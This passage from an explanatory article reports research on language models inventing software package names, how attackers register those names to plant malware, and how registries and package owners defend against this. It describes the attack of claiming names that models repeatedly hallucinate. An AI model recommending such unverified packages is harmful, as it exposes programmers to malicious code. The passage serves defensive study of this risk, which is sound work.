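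Attackers seem to have used few of these names so far. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. A list of 104 of the names was accidentally public for most of that period. One name on the list was registered, compared with 24 of the other 2,178, so publication had no visible effect, though the main comparison could have detected only a large one. But the models also kept recommending at least 23 names under which someone had published malware, even after the registries had removed it.

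Checking that a package exists does not remove the risk of installing a malicious one. Spracklen and colleagues point out in *Package Hallucinations* (2025) that the check succeeds once an attacker has registered the invented name.

Programmers do not seem to get better code by accepting this risk. In Spracklen and colleagues' tests, the models that suggested the fewest different packages also invented the fewest, and they scored highest on code quality. However, when the researchers retrained models on examples without invented packages, the rate of invention fell by more than 80%, but the code became noticeably worse.

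### Who can use a repeated guess

An interface designer can learn very little from a guess that a model makes only once, because it may be an accident of sampling. If the model writes `tx.create` repeatedly, the designer can reasonably conclude that something about the task makes that name likely. Attackers also prefer repeated names, because a package name that never recurs will attract no victims.

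The most widely shared inventions seem to have ordinary causes. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, and 54 of these were one character away from a real package's name. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and that models extend naming habits to cases where they don't apply. If so, a package's owner can learn from a repeated wrong name what people call the package, which also makes that name a good target for an attacker.

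The outcome then depends on who can create the feature or package that the model invented. Only Instant could add `tx.create` to its own library, and until it did, the call produced an error. On a public registry, the first person to claim a free name usually gets it. Outsiders cannot claim four of the 104 names because those four begin with "@ember/", an npm prefix that belongs to the organisation behind the Ember framework.

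Owners and registries can use the same information defensively. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its prohibited names and naming rules blocked all but 41 of the names on an earlier version of the list. A package's owner can also be the first to register a wrong name that models are likely to use for it. One of the 25 newly registered packages was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation.
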